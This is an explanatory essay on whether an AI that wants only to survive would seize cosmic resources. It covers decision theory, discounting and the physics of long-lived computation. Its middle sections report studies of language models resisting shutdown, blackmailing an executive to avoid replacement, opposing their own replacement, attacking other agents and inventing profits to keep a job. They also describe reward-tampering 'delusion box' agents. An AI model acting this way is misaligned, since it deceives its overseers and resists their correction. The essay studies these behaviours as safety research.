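Under the first definition, survival gives an agent more power than death. A dead agent cannot affect anything, so it has only one lottery. A living agent could usually get nearly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. Free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Under the second definition, an agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain power.

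These definitions leave many situations unranked, and Tarsney proved that no definition of power can rank every pair and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. Situation A lets it rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Situation B lets it raise any one outcome's probability to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and hates the fourth prefers A, because it can be certain of avoiding the fourth. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 50% chance of that outcome instead of 33%. The kind of power an agent wants can therefore depend on how many of the outcomes it likes.

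Real choices usually involve gaining one kind of power and losing another, so the theorems may predict little in a world with many competing agents. They predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want such power, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

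Tarsney assumed a finite number of outcomes, an agent that maximises expected value, and no aversion to seeking power for its own sake. The results also don't show that gaining power requires taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so agreeable that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. An AI that wanted the same matter as everyone else would be competing with them for it.

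### Whether a rational AI must keep its goal

Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to protect their final goals, since an AI that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer of them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argued that rationality, in the sense of taking suitable means to one's goals, doesn't require keeping those goals. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had.

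A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objected with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake then, while she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that abandoning a goal can't make an agent fail at a goal it still has, because the failure comes only after the goal is gone. The critic's argument is stronger. An agent is irrational if it neglects a necessary step toward its goal, and Marian does that on the first day, regardless of when the failure occurs.

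Another participant showed that the dispute depends on how an agent judges the future. Let $V_t$ be what the agent values at time $t$, and $s_t$ the state of the world then. An agent could try to maximise either of these totals:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_{0}(s_t)\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\right]$$

An AI might judge every future year by the goal it has now, which gives it a reason to protect that goal. Or it might judge each year by whatever goal it will have then, in which case it would do best to switch at once to a very easy goal. Southan agreed that AIs might well be of the first kind, but regarded this as a further assumption that doesn't follow from rationality alone. A survival goal that adds up future years is of the first kind, because it counts the AI's existence in a distant year whether or not the AI will still care about surviving by then.

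### Goals with limits

Designers might prevent expansion by limiting the AI's goal. *Superintelligence 12* suggests short time horizons, goals that take few resources to achieve, and an aversion to risk, which could make huge investments in expansion less attractive to the AI.

A deadline is most effective at limiting very distant expansion. If an AI wants only to exist for the next thousand years, and nothing later counts toward its goal, it can benefit only from matter that helps it within that time. Even at the speed of light, a probe could travel no more than 500 light-years and still send anything back in time. That region contains perhaps one or two million stars, a minute fraction of the $10^{21}$ in the reachable universe. But it also includes the Earth, so the deadline alone would not stop the AI from using our planet. And unless the AI's makers planned for it, probes launched before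 the deadline might keep copying themselves afterward, when the AI would have no reason to stop them.

Even a cap on utility, which sounds safer still, would leave an AI with a reason to keep acting. An AI that got full value from existing for a million years, and nothing more from existing longer, could never be certain of reaching a million, so it would keep trying to improve its chances. Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips is in the same position, because another check could always make it a little surer that each one met the specification. If it starts with a one-in-a-thousand doubt and every check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, ten checks leave a doubt of one in ten trillion, and an eleventh would still help a little.

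The AI would keep checking forever only if checking didn't reduce anything it cared about. If each check lowered its score by even a billionth, the AI in this example would stop after six. A cap combined with a small penalty for using resources could therefore stop expansion, as long as the AI couldn't avoid the penalty. A cap can also prevent a dangerous conquest without any penalty. If the AI already had a 99.9999% chance of reaching its million years, taking over the world could add at most one in a million to that chance, so even a 1% risk of dying in the attempt would be far too high. It might still launch a probe that carried no risk.

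Risk aversion has a similar effect. An AI that cares equally about each tenfold increase in its lifespan would choose a certain million years over a gamble with a 50% chance of 100 billion years and a 50% chance of only one. A million years is six tenfold increases above one year, while the gamble averages five and a half. An AI that valued every year equally would take the gamble, since its average lifespan would be about 50 billion years. But a risk-averse AI would also have a stronger desire for backup copies and spare fuel, because they reduce risk, so it might avoid wars and still hoard matter wherever that was safe.

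In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, one reader suggested that AIs should imitate people, who often settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. A satisficing AI might accept any plan that gave it a 95% chance of lasting a million years. Such a goal doesn't require expansion, but it doesn't forbid it either. A plan to seize the galaxy might also reach 95%, and the AI could adopt that plan if it thought of it first. If the target were 99.9999999% over a trillion years, no modest plan might meet it.

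Another reader proposed telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world. The reader argued that if the AI can understand "ten paperclips", it should be able to understand the rest of the instruction. That might well be true, but the AI must also want to obey the rest, and its makers would have to decide how much disturbance to allow, since even making ten paperclips disturbs the world a little.

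### Discounting and the next probe

Discounting seems to offer the simplest limit, since an AI that cares mostly about the near future should have little interest in distant galaxies. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a year of existence a thousand years from now is worth

$$\frac{1}{1.01^{1000}} \approx \frac{1}{21{,}000}$$

of a year now, or about 25 minutes. All the years after that, added together, are worth less than two days of existence today. An AI with this discount rate would turn down immortality starting in a thousand years if it had to give up this week to get it.

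Bostrom replied that discounting shrinks what the AI gives up along with what it gains. Suppose that in a thousand years the AI can build a probe by giving up a year of existence, and that the probe will soon give it two extra years. Discounted to today, the loss is worth 25 minutes and the gain 50. Neither matters much now, but the gain is still twice the loss, and when the time comes the AI will launch the probe. The same holds a million years from now, so discounting doesn't by itself set a date after which expansion stops.

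Bostrom added that this was true only up to "a constant factor", which can matter a great deal. The loss comes at launch and the gain comes later, so the gain is discounted more. If the two extra years came 50 years after launch, they would be worth about 30 minutes today, and the AI would still go ahead. If they came after 100 years, they would be worth about 18 minutes, and it would not. In this example, the AI would go ahead only if the extra years came within about 70 years of launch.

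An AI could therefore spread through much of a galaxy at this discount rate, because neighbouring stars are often only a few light-years apart and each short hop might be worth making. Galaxies are much farther apart, and the Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. Even if a one-kilogram probe were certain to win the AI a galaxy of $10^{42}$ kilograms, and every kilogram were equally valuable, the gain would justify a wait of only about 10,000 years. So at 1% a year the AI would not fly directly to Andromeda, though it might get there if stray stars along the way allowed much shorter hops.

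Discounting may also stop expansion before it begins. Bostrom noted elsewhere that a singleton with a very high discount rate might not invest in new technology, and self-copying probes need a lot of development before they bring in any resources. Turner conjectured in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that if instrumental convergence exists in a situation at one discount rate, it exists at almost all of them. But instrumental convergence here means only that some actions are best for more goals than others, and those actions could be quite different at a discount rate of 1% than at zero.

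### When the goal is known to be survival

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an experimental study of language models, concludes that the philosophical criticisms do not refute the safety concern but change what evidence it needs. We already have much of that evidence for the AI in the 2023 comment, because we know what it wants from the description. We don't have to count possible goals or treat its desires as random. It would choose safety over Russian roulette in Gallow's example. It would choose Dreamland only if it expected to survive longer there.

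Thorstad's reason for not robbing banks doesn't help either, because this AI cares only about survival. Adding some concern for people might not be enough. An AI that considered the loss of humanity as bad as losing a billion years of its own existence would still sacrifice us for a plan that added two billion years to its expected life. An undiscounted survival goal has no upper limit, so a large enough possible gain can outweigh any fixed amount of concern. To protect us, the concern would have to either be an absolute prohibition or grow with what the AI stood to gain.

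The timing problem leaves open the possibility that the AI will stop wanting to survive, which would end its reason for expanding. But nothing in the argument makes this likely. If the AI identifies itself with its final goal, losing that goal would count as death, and the AI would guard against it as carefully as against any other way of dying.

Gallow warned against assuming that a superintelligence could acquire resources with little downside, because a downside is whatever an agent doesn't want, and we may not know what that is. The point still applies to an AI that only wants to survive, but we know the only downside for it is a shorter life. It would take a galaxy unless the attempt put more years of its life at risk than the galaxy could add.

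## Whether an AI would have survival as its final goal

The commenter under *Prediction* chose the AI's goal for the sake of argument. Developers can't choose a trained system's final goals so directly, and its behaviour may not reveal them. An AI that resists shutdown may value its own existence, or it may only want to finish a job, in which case it would have little use for a galaxy's resources afterwards.

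### Telling the two motives apart

Suppose an AI is translating a library when its operators decide to shut it down. If it cares only about the translation, it has a reason to resist until it finishes the last book, but not afterward. It also wouldn't mind being replaced by a system it trusted to do the work equally well. An AI whose final goal was survival would resist in both cases. It would also refuse to sacrifice itself to save the library, whereas an AI that cared only about the translation would agree to.

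None of these tests is foolproof. A paperclip maximizer never finishes its task, so testers would have to offer it a better paperclip maker and see whether it stepped aside. An AI that identifies itself with its final goal might accept a successor with the same goal and still want to survive. An AI that recognised the test could behave as the testers hoped until the test ended.

### The survival agent

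A precise definition of an AI that wants only to survive comes from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their survival agent is an idealized planner with unlimited computing power. Its utility at step $t$ is

$$u_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t = c_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c_0$ is its original code and $c_t$ is its code at that step. It adds up its utility over a fixed number of future steps and ignores everything later. This is a narrow idea of survival, because the agent gains nothing from any step it spends running an improved version of its program.

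Ring and Orseau argued that a reinforcement learning agent can end up behaving in the same way. They imagined giving it a "delusion box", which lets it replace whatever its sensors report, including its reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent will set its reward to 1. It will do so, at the latest, when its confidence that the box exists passes

$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. An agent that expected 0.8 from honest work would switch by the time it was about 83% sure.

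After that, its reward can fall only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau considered a simplified world in which the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the best way to get reward is also the best way to survive. This agent would build a fortress around its own program, much as Cohen's agent builds one around a camera.

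Agents that seek a particular goal or try to predict their inputs also come to resemble survival agents. However, using the delusion box blinds them to the world, which makes it harder for them to watch for danger. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids the box because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself, and it protects its code only to keep learning. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends basing an agent's utility on its model of the world rather than on its inputs. An agent that knew it had faked a reading would then gain nothing from the fake.

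The survival agent may also stop exploring. If it becomes confident enough that pressing a certain button would erase its code for one step, it will never press the button again, so it will never find out if the button later becomes harmless or useful. Von Wendt and the commenter disagreed about when an AI would run out of useful things to learn, but an AI that valued only survival might give up some research much earlier because it considered the experiments too dangerous.

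### Why the sign of the reward matters

Whether an idealized agent avoids death can depend on where its reward scale starts. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) defined death as the point after which an agent neither observes nor acts. They proved that an agent that adds up its expected rewards treats death as getting a reward of 0 at every later step.

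Imagine a cleaning robot with ten days left to run. It gets 0.9 for each day in a clean house and 0.3 for each day in a dirty one. Now subtract 1 from every reward:

| Outcome | Original total | Total after subtracting 1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days in a clean house | 9 | −1 |
| Ten days in a dirty house | 3 | −7 |
| Immediate death | 0 | 0 |

The robot still prefers a clean house to a dirty one by the same six points, but death is now its best outcome instead of its worst. Subtracting a constant normally makes no difference because it lowers every option equally, but here it lowers only the options in which the robot stays alive. The designer could undo the change by also giving death a reward of −1 a day.

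Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows exactly how its environment works never chooses certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative and it has some option worth more than nothing. If its rewards are all negative, it chooses death as soon as it can. They suggested that negative rewards might make an AI destroy itself once it was capable enough to be dangerous, but warned that a suicidal AI would be dangerous too. A survival goal that gives 1 for each year alive and 0 for each year dead makes an AI avoid death, but if it gave 0 for both, the AI wouldn't care whether it lived or died.

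An agent that has to learn about its environment faces a different problem, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts out thinking that its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death each year. After surviving for 30 years, it should think there is only about a 4% chance that its world is dangerous. But the few agents that survive 30 years in the dangerous world will also conclude, wrongly, that their world is probably safe. Martin and colleagues proved a similar result for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its experience. As long as it survives, its estimate of its risk of death falls towards zero, even if the danger is real. A lone AI might therefore relax its defences too soon. An AI with many copies could estimate the danger better by counting how many it had lost.

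### Swapping a hard goal for an easy one

An AI might also start with some other goal and replace it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical agent that plays chess through a text interface and wants the reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal with one command, so that every situation counts as perfect. After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing the goal back.

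The outcome depends on whether the agent judges the future by its later goals or its present one, as in the dispute over whether a rational AI must keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that uses its later goals gets the highest possible score by swapping its goal. An agent that uses its present goal leaves it alone, but only if it foresees how the change would affect its behaviour. Otherwise it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. But if training mistakenly gave the foresighted agent a survival goal, it would resist any attempt to remove that goal.

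The swap doesn't always produce an AI that wants to survive. Everitt and colleagues thought that in the worst case the agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, while in milder cases it wouldn't mind being shut down. They left open what determines which of these happens, but Martin and colleagues' result suggests that it may depend on how the new goal scores being off. If the goal gives the agent 1 for every step it is running and nothing afterwards, the agent will try to keep running, but if being off also counts as perfect, it has no reason to object to shutdown.

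These agents also have limited interest in the distant future, unlike the AI in the 2023 comment. Everitt and colleagues assumed that their agents discount the future, and Ring and Orseau's survival agent looks only a fixed number of steps ahead.

### Shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down, and it counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports the results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

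The models had unfinished work, so they may have resisted only to complete it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment that tested this explanation. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
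|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might arrive, and it should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown had priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after its deletion | 100% |
| To shut down after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. The final condition tests the case of the translator with no books left, and all three models behaved as if they cared about the job. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate in that situation is unlikely to be above about 0.3%.

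However, a model may not have believed that it was in danger. In a third of the runs where Gemini got no warning and failed to comply, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind did not rule out a mild preference for survival. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that Palisade's models resisted shutdown more when they were told that they would never run again. That warning should not have affected a model whose only goal was to finish its maths problems, unless the model took it as a hint about what the test was for.

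A reader of the Google DeepMind work objected that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will resist shutdown in order to finish a task. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow version of the idea, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, and are not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. Both explanations treat survival as a means to something else, so neither describes an AI that only wants to survive.

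The same difficulty affects a well-known test that Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic gave each of 16 models work at a fictional company, where emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Several models threatened to expose the affair. According to Chin, the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their assigned goals. Chin also reports that training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs later cut the blackmail rate in an Anthropic test from 65% to 19%, and that more recent Claude models had blackmail rates at or near zero on the original test.

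### Replacement tests

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to decide whether a company should replace its current AI system with a slightly better one. Each model made the decision twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model opposed the replacement as the current system but supported it as the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, and 13 models exceeded 40%.

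The bias depended partly on how the prompt described the replacement. One Qwen model's rate fell from 77% to 68% when the prompt called the replacement a fine-tuned version of the old system. For a version of the model that reasoned before answering, the rate fell from 33% to 17%. Calling the replacement a competitor raised both rates by about five points. We would expect this if the models regarded a modified version as partly themselves.

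However, the models may have been playing the part that the prompt assigned. The effect of reasoning fits this explanation better, since thinking for longer should not halve a model's stable wish to survive, unless the model has worked out that it is being tested. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledged that their measure shows what models choose, not why. Even a low score is hard to interpret. In a comparison using real performance figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to let weaker models replace it, so it may have been too deferential to judge the options fairly. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models protecting other models from shutdown, which an AI that cared only about its own survival would have no direct reason to do.

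### Models in a world where they can die

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight language models as agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that gather food on a grid. Each agent used energy whether it moved or stayed still, and died when it ran out. It could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

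In an experiment by Masumori and Ikegami, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50%, and the other five models never attacked. One of those five, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the prompt also told the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked as often as before. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per condition, so a difference of one or two trials means little.

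Two explanations have been suggested for why models act to survive, and neither requires survival to be a final goal. Masumori and Ikegami suggested that models absorb survival habits from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. GPT-4o's response to the extra sentence fits that idea, because in stories, too, characters in a game behave differently from people in a famine. Chin reports another suggestion, from Palisade, that training on maths and coding problems rewards models for getting around obstacles. That would explain why the models in the Google DeepMind experiment stopped resisting once they had finished their work.

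In another experiment, agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would kill them. Four models obeyed in only a third of trials, although GPT-4o-mini obeyed in only half even when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. The obedient agents made only about half as much progress as they did on the safe path, probably because the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, the experiment doesn't test the same thing as asking whether the translator would die for the library, because an agent that cared only about the treasure also had no good reason to enter the poison. Refusing would then be weak evidence of a wish to live.

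Even in this small world, models with the same instructions behaved differently when food was plentiful. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly settled down once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang et al., 2026) tested models under a more familiar threat, the loss of a job. Each model acted as a financial agent that had to report a company's results for five years, knowing that the agent would be dismissed after repeated losses. All four models reported the two profitable years correctly. In the last of the three loss-making years, three models invented a profit in four runs out of five, and the fourth did so in two out of five. The models may have been trying to keep their jobs, but comparing good and bad years can't by itself rule out that they wanted to give the company good news.

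Lu and colleagues also gave 20 models 1,000 choices between behaving ethically and preserving themselves. Each model had to write a public answer and an "inner thought" that others supposedly wouldn't see. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in under 1% of its public answers but in 93% of its inner thoughts. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose it in its inner thoughts, although it refused to answer in about two-thirds of the cases. Asking for both a public answer and a hidden thought may lead a model to invent a conflict between them, so the 93% isn't a reliable measure of what GPT-5-Chat wants.

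### Mixed aims and distant futures

Developers can train a model to argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on answers that treated shutdown as a loss of accumulated knowledge, working relationships and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 new conversations and scored their self-preserving behaviour from 1 to 10. One conversation scored 8 because the model clearly argued for its survival, though it didn't refuse to shut down or deceive anyone. Such a model may have learned to talk this way without acquiring a goal that would guide its actions in other situations.

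A trained system probably has many aims, and the balance between them may not be stable. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple simulations, such as keeping two levels in a body close to their targets. Each model ran each of four tasks ten times, for 100 steps per run, and saw a separate score for every aim. The models often did well for tens of steps, then began pushing one number as high as possible and neglecting the others, even when the penalties outweighed the gains. An AI might come to pursue survival and neglect its other aims in the same way. But the numbers the models pushed up had nothing to do with their own survival, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose thought the models might just have been repeating their earlier actions.

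Even a weak wish to survive could make an AI behave like the one in the comment, provided it cared as much about distant years as near ones. Suppose it values finishing all its other work at 1 and each year of its existence at one billionth. If it doesn't discount the future, a plan that adds ten billion years to its expected life is worth ten times as much as all its other work. If it discounts the future at 1% a year, even living forever is worth only about a ten-millionth as much as that work.

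None of these experiments measured how a model compares existence next year with existence in a million years. Researchers could test this by offering a model with no work left a choice between running for another hour now and a one-in-ten chance of running for a million years, starting a thousand years from now. A model whose final goal was to exist for as long as possible would take the gamble however the researchers described it.

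## How much longer more matter would let an AI last

An AI that valued the distant future as much as the present would care how many more years another star could give it. That depends on three limits: a working machine uses up energy, it needs somewhere to put its waste heat, and the matter it runs on may eventually decay.

### Energy and heat

Calculating doesn't have to use up energy. In principle, a computer can work out an answer, copy it, and then run the whole calculation backwards, which returns it to its starting state and recovers almost all the energy. Erasing information is different. The Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961, is the least energy it takes to erase one bit:

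$$E = kT\ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero. Erasing a bit takes at least $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space today, the minimum is a hundredth of that, $2.9 \times 10^{-23}$ joules.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) explain in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that even a computer that ran every calculation reversibly would have to erase bits to clear memory and correct errors. Erasing bits uses energy, so an AI could slow its energy use but never stop it.

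A colder AI could live longer on the same fuel. Suppose its repairs involve erasing $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ bits every second. At the Landauer limit, that takes a megawatt at 300 K but only 10 kilowatts at 3 K. Cooling from 300 K to 3 K would therefore extend the AI's life as much as collecting a hundred times as much fuel.

The difficulty is getting rid of the heat, because the power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. At 300 K, about 2,200 square metres can radiate a megawatt. At 3 K, even under a much colder sky, the AI would need 2,200 square kilometres to radiate just 10 kilowatts. It would also have to spend energy on refrigeration to stay colder than its surroundings.

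### Dyson's plan for living forever

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether life could continue forever on a limited supply of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure and not on flesh and blood, so a mind could move into whatever material suited a cold universe. He also assumed that such a mind could slow its thinking in proportion to its temperature. If it halved its temperature, it would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power, so it would get twice as many thoughts from each joule.

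The mind couldn't last forever just by slowing down. As the temperature drops, the power that Dyson's thin, spread-out radiators can radiate falls with the cube of the temperature, faster than the mind's power use falls. Below a certain temperature, the mind would produce heat faster than it could shed it. It would have to stay above that temperature, keep using some minimum amount of power, and eventually run out of fuel.

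Dyson's solution was hibernation. The mind would stop thinking for long periods while its radiator went on shedding heat. In his example, both the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake fall in proportion to $t^{-3/8}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. The rate of thinking then falls as $t^{-3/4}$ and the average power as $t^{-9/8}$. Over the whole future, starting from today's age $t_0$,

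$$\int_{t_0}^{\infty} t^{-3/4}\,dt = \infty \qquad \text{but} \qquad \int_{t_0}^{\infty} t^{-9/8}\,dt < \infty$$

so the mind has infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy. When the universe was a hundred million times its present age, a society that started at 300 K would run at 0.3 K, spend a thousandth of its time awake and use a billionth of its original power.

Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on about $6 \times 10^{30}$ joules, which the Sun gives off in a few hours. If that were right, a second star would not extend an AI's lifespan, because a tiny part of the first star's energy would already be enough for it to last forever. More matter would only let the AI support a larger mind.

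### Why the energy runs out

Dyson wrote before anyone knew that the expansion of the universe was accelerating. Krauss and Starkman showed in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that his plan fails if dark energy keeps a constant density. Space would then have a minimum temperature of about $10^{-30}$ K, because the horizon around every observer gives off faint radiation. A radiator can't cool below that temperature, so the energy each thought takes would eventually stop falling, and a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

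They argued that hibernation would fail in any universe that expands forever, even without this minimum. A sleeping mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break. If it breaks during hibernation, the mind won't wake up to repair it. The mind would also lose thermal contact with its surroundings as the background radiation thinned out, which would make it harder to shed heat.

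Krauss and Starkman's most general argument is that a machine of finite size has a finite number of possible states, so it must either erase old information, which takes energy, or go through the same states again. They didn't think repeating the same states forever counted as life. An AI whose only goal was to exist might accept the repetition, but it would still need energy to repair itself.

Krauss and Starkman also concluded that no civilisation could gather infinite energy in an expanding universe, however dark energy behaves, which would rule out an AI finding new fuel forever. Matter thins out as space expands, and radiation thins out even faster, so a collector has to draw on an ever larger region to maintain its supply. Gravity can pull matter in from a distance, but beyond a certain range the expansion carries matter away faster than a collector can pull it in. If structures in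 the universe kept growing instead, the matter would end up in an enormous black hole along with anyone who had gathered it. Krauss and Starkman still thought that beings with metabolisms like ours could in principle find enough energy to last more than $10^{50}$ years.

Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, found an exception. If space expands slightly faster in some directions than in others, light travelling in different directions cools at different rates, and an engine can use the temperature difference to power a computer. They proved that in certain universes this energy source never runs out, so a civilisation could process unlimited information even if its engines became steadily less efficient. This holds however small the difference in expansion is. The exception doesn't apply if dark energy is constant, because the accelerating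 expansion evens out the difference too quickly.

### How much an AI could bring home

The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits how much fuel can reach any one place. Gravity holds the galaxies in a cluster together, but the clusters move apart. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that typical clusters will be cut off from one another in about 120 billion years. An AI that had filled a thousand clusters would then have a thousand separate stores of fuel. If each store could run a copy of the AI for a trillion trillion years, all thousand copies would stop at about the same time. The extra clusters would protect the AI against accidents, but no copy could use another cluster's fuel to last longer.

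To lengthen the life of one copy, the AI would have to bring the fuel home before the clusters separated. *Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) describes self-copying machines that spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, convert the matter they find into radiation and beam it back. Only machines in the nearest eighth of the reachable volume could send anything back, and the expansion of space would remove, on average, seven-eighths of the returning light's energy. The AI would therefore receive a sixty-fourth of the total, or about $3.5 \times 10^{67}$ joules, which is as much energy as completely converting $2 \times 10^{20}$ Suns into radiation would release.

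Sandberg and colleagues considered moving the matter itself, using some of it as rocket fuel. Even if the AI's machines went out at the speed of light, only about 8% of the matter within their reach would arrive at the home supercluster, but that would still multiply the supercluster's mass about 2,700 times. The increase would be much smaller if the rockets couldn't use dark matter or thin gas. The AI would have to start early, because every delay puts more matter out of reach.

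These estimates assume that dark energy is constant, which results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) have made less certain. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) reported hints of change in a map covering the past 11 billion years. Physicists measure the strength of such evidence in sigmas and usually require five to call something a discovery. According to EPFL, a Swiss university whose scientists joined the project, the evidence was between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which other measurements the researchers included.

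A later analysis slightly weakened the case for changing dark energy. DESI's researchers had found a 3.1 sigma preference for it when they combined their data with measurements of the microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, according to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026). *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) used more information about how galaxies cluster and found a 2.8 sigma preference with the same kind of combination. DESI's data alone showed no significant preference. The full five-year analysis should come out in 2027, according to *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report on volny.centrum.cz.

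Even if dark energy is changing, nobody knows what it will do over trillions of years. If it gradually faded away, the minimum temperature would disappear along with the horizon. Barrow and Hervik's engines might also work if the expansion were uneven enough. But Krauss and Starkman's argument that the total energy is finite would still apply.

Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the universe will end in a Big Crunch. The collapse would kill the AI however much fuel it had left, unless it found a way out of the universe. Dyson had already calculated that thinking faster as the universe heated up wouldn't help, because even an infinite supply of energy would allow only a finite number of extra thoughts. But if the universe keeps expanding, dark energy won't affect how long fuel already at home lasts at constant power.

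### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues saw the falling temperature of space as a reason to wait. They suggested that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations may have already gathered their matter and gone to sleep until the universe is colder. They called this aestivation, the word for how some animals sleep through a hot summer.

If dark energy stays constant, the background temperature will fall from about 3 K to about $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ K over the next 1.4 trillion years and then level off. By Landauer's formula, a joule will then erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can today. On these figures, the energy in the Earth's mass could eventually power more computation than all the energy in the observable universe could now.

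The full gain would be hard to obtain, because at the lowest temperatures a supercluster-sized computer would take about $10^{17}$ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues suggested that a civilisation might instead start work at about $10^{-8}$ K, after some 270 billion years, when further cooling would no longer reduce its computing errors much. Each joule would then erase about 300 million times as many bits as today.

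Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that most of this gain is an illusion. Landauer's formula gives the energy it takes to move one bit's worth of disorder into surroundings at temperature $T$. But a computer can put the disorder into any object that still has room for more, instead of into the sky, and the universe has plenty of such objects.

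Suppose an AI has a hot rock and a cold rock. Heat flowing from one to the other can drive an engine, and the engine can clear the AI's memory by moving the disorder into the cold rock. The number of bits the AI can erase depends on how far the rocks are from reaching the same temperature. The temperature of the sky doesn't affect that number, so the AI can erase as many bits now as it could later, as long as it doesn't let heat leak away.

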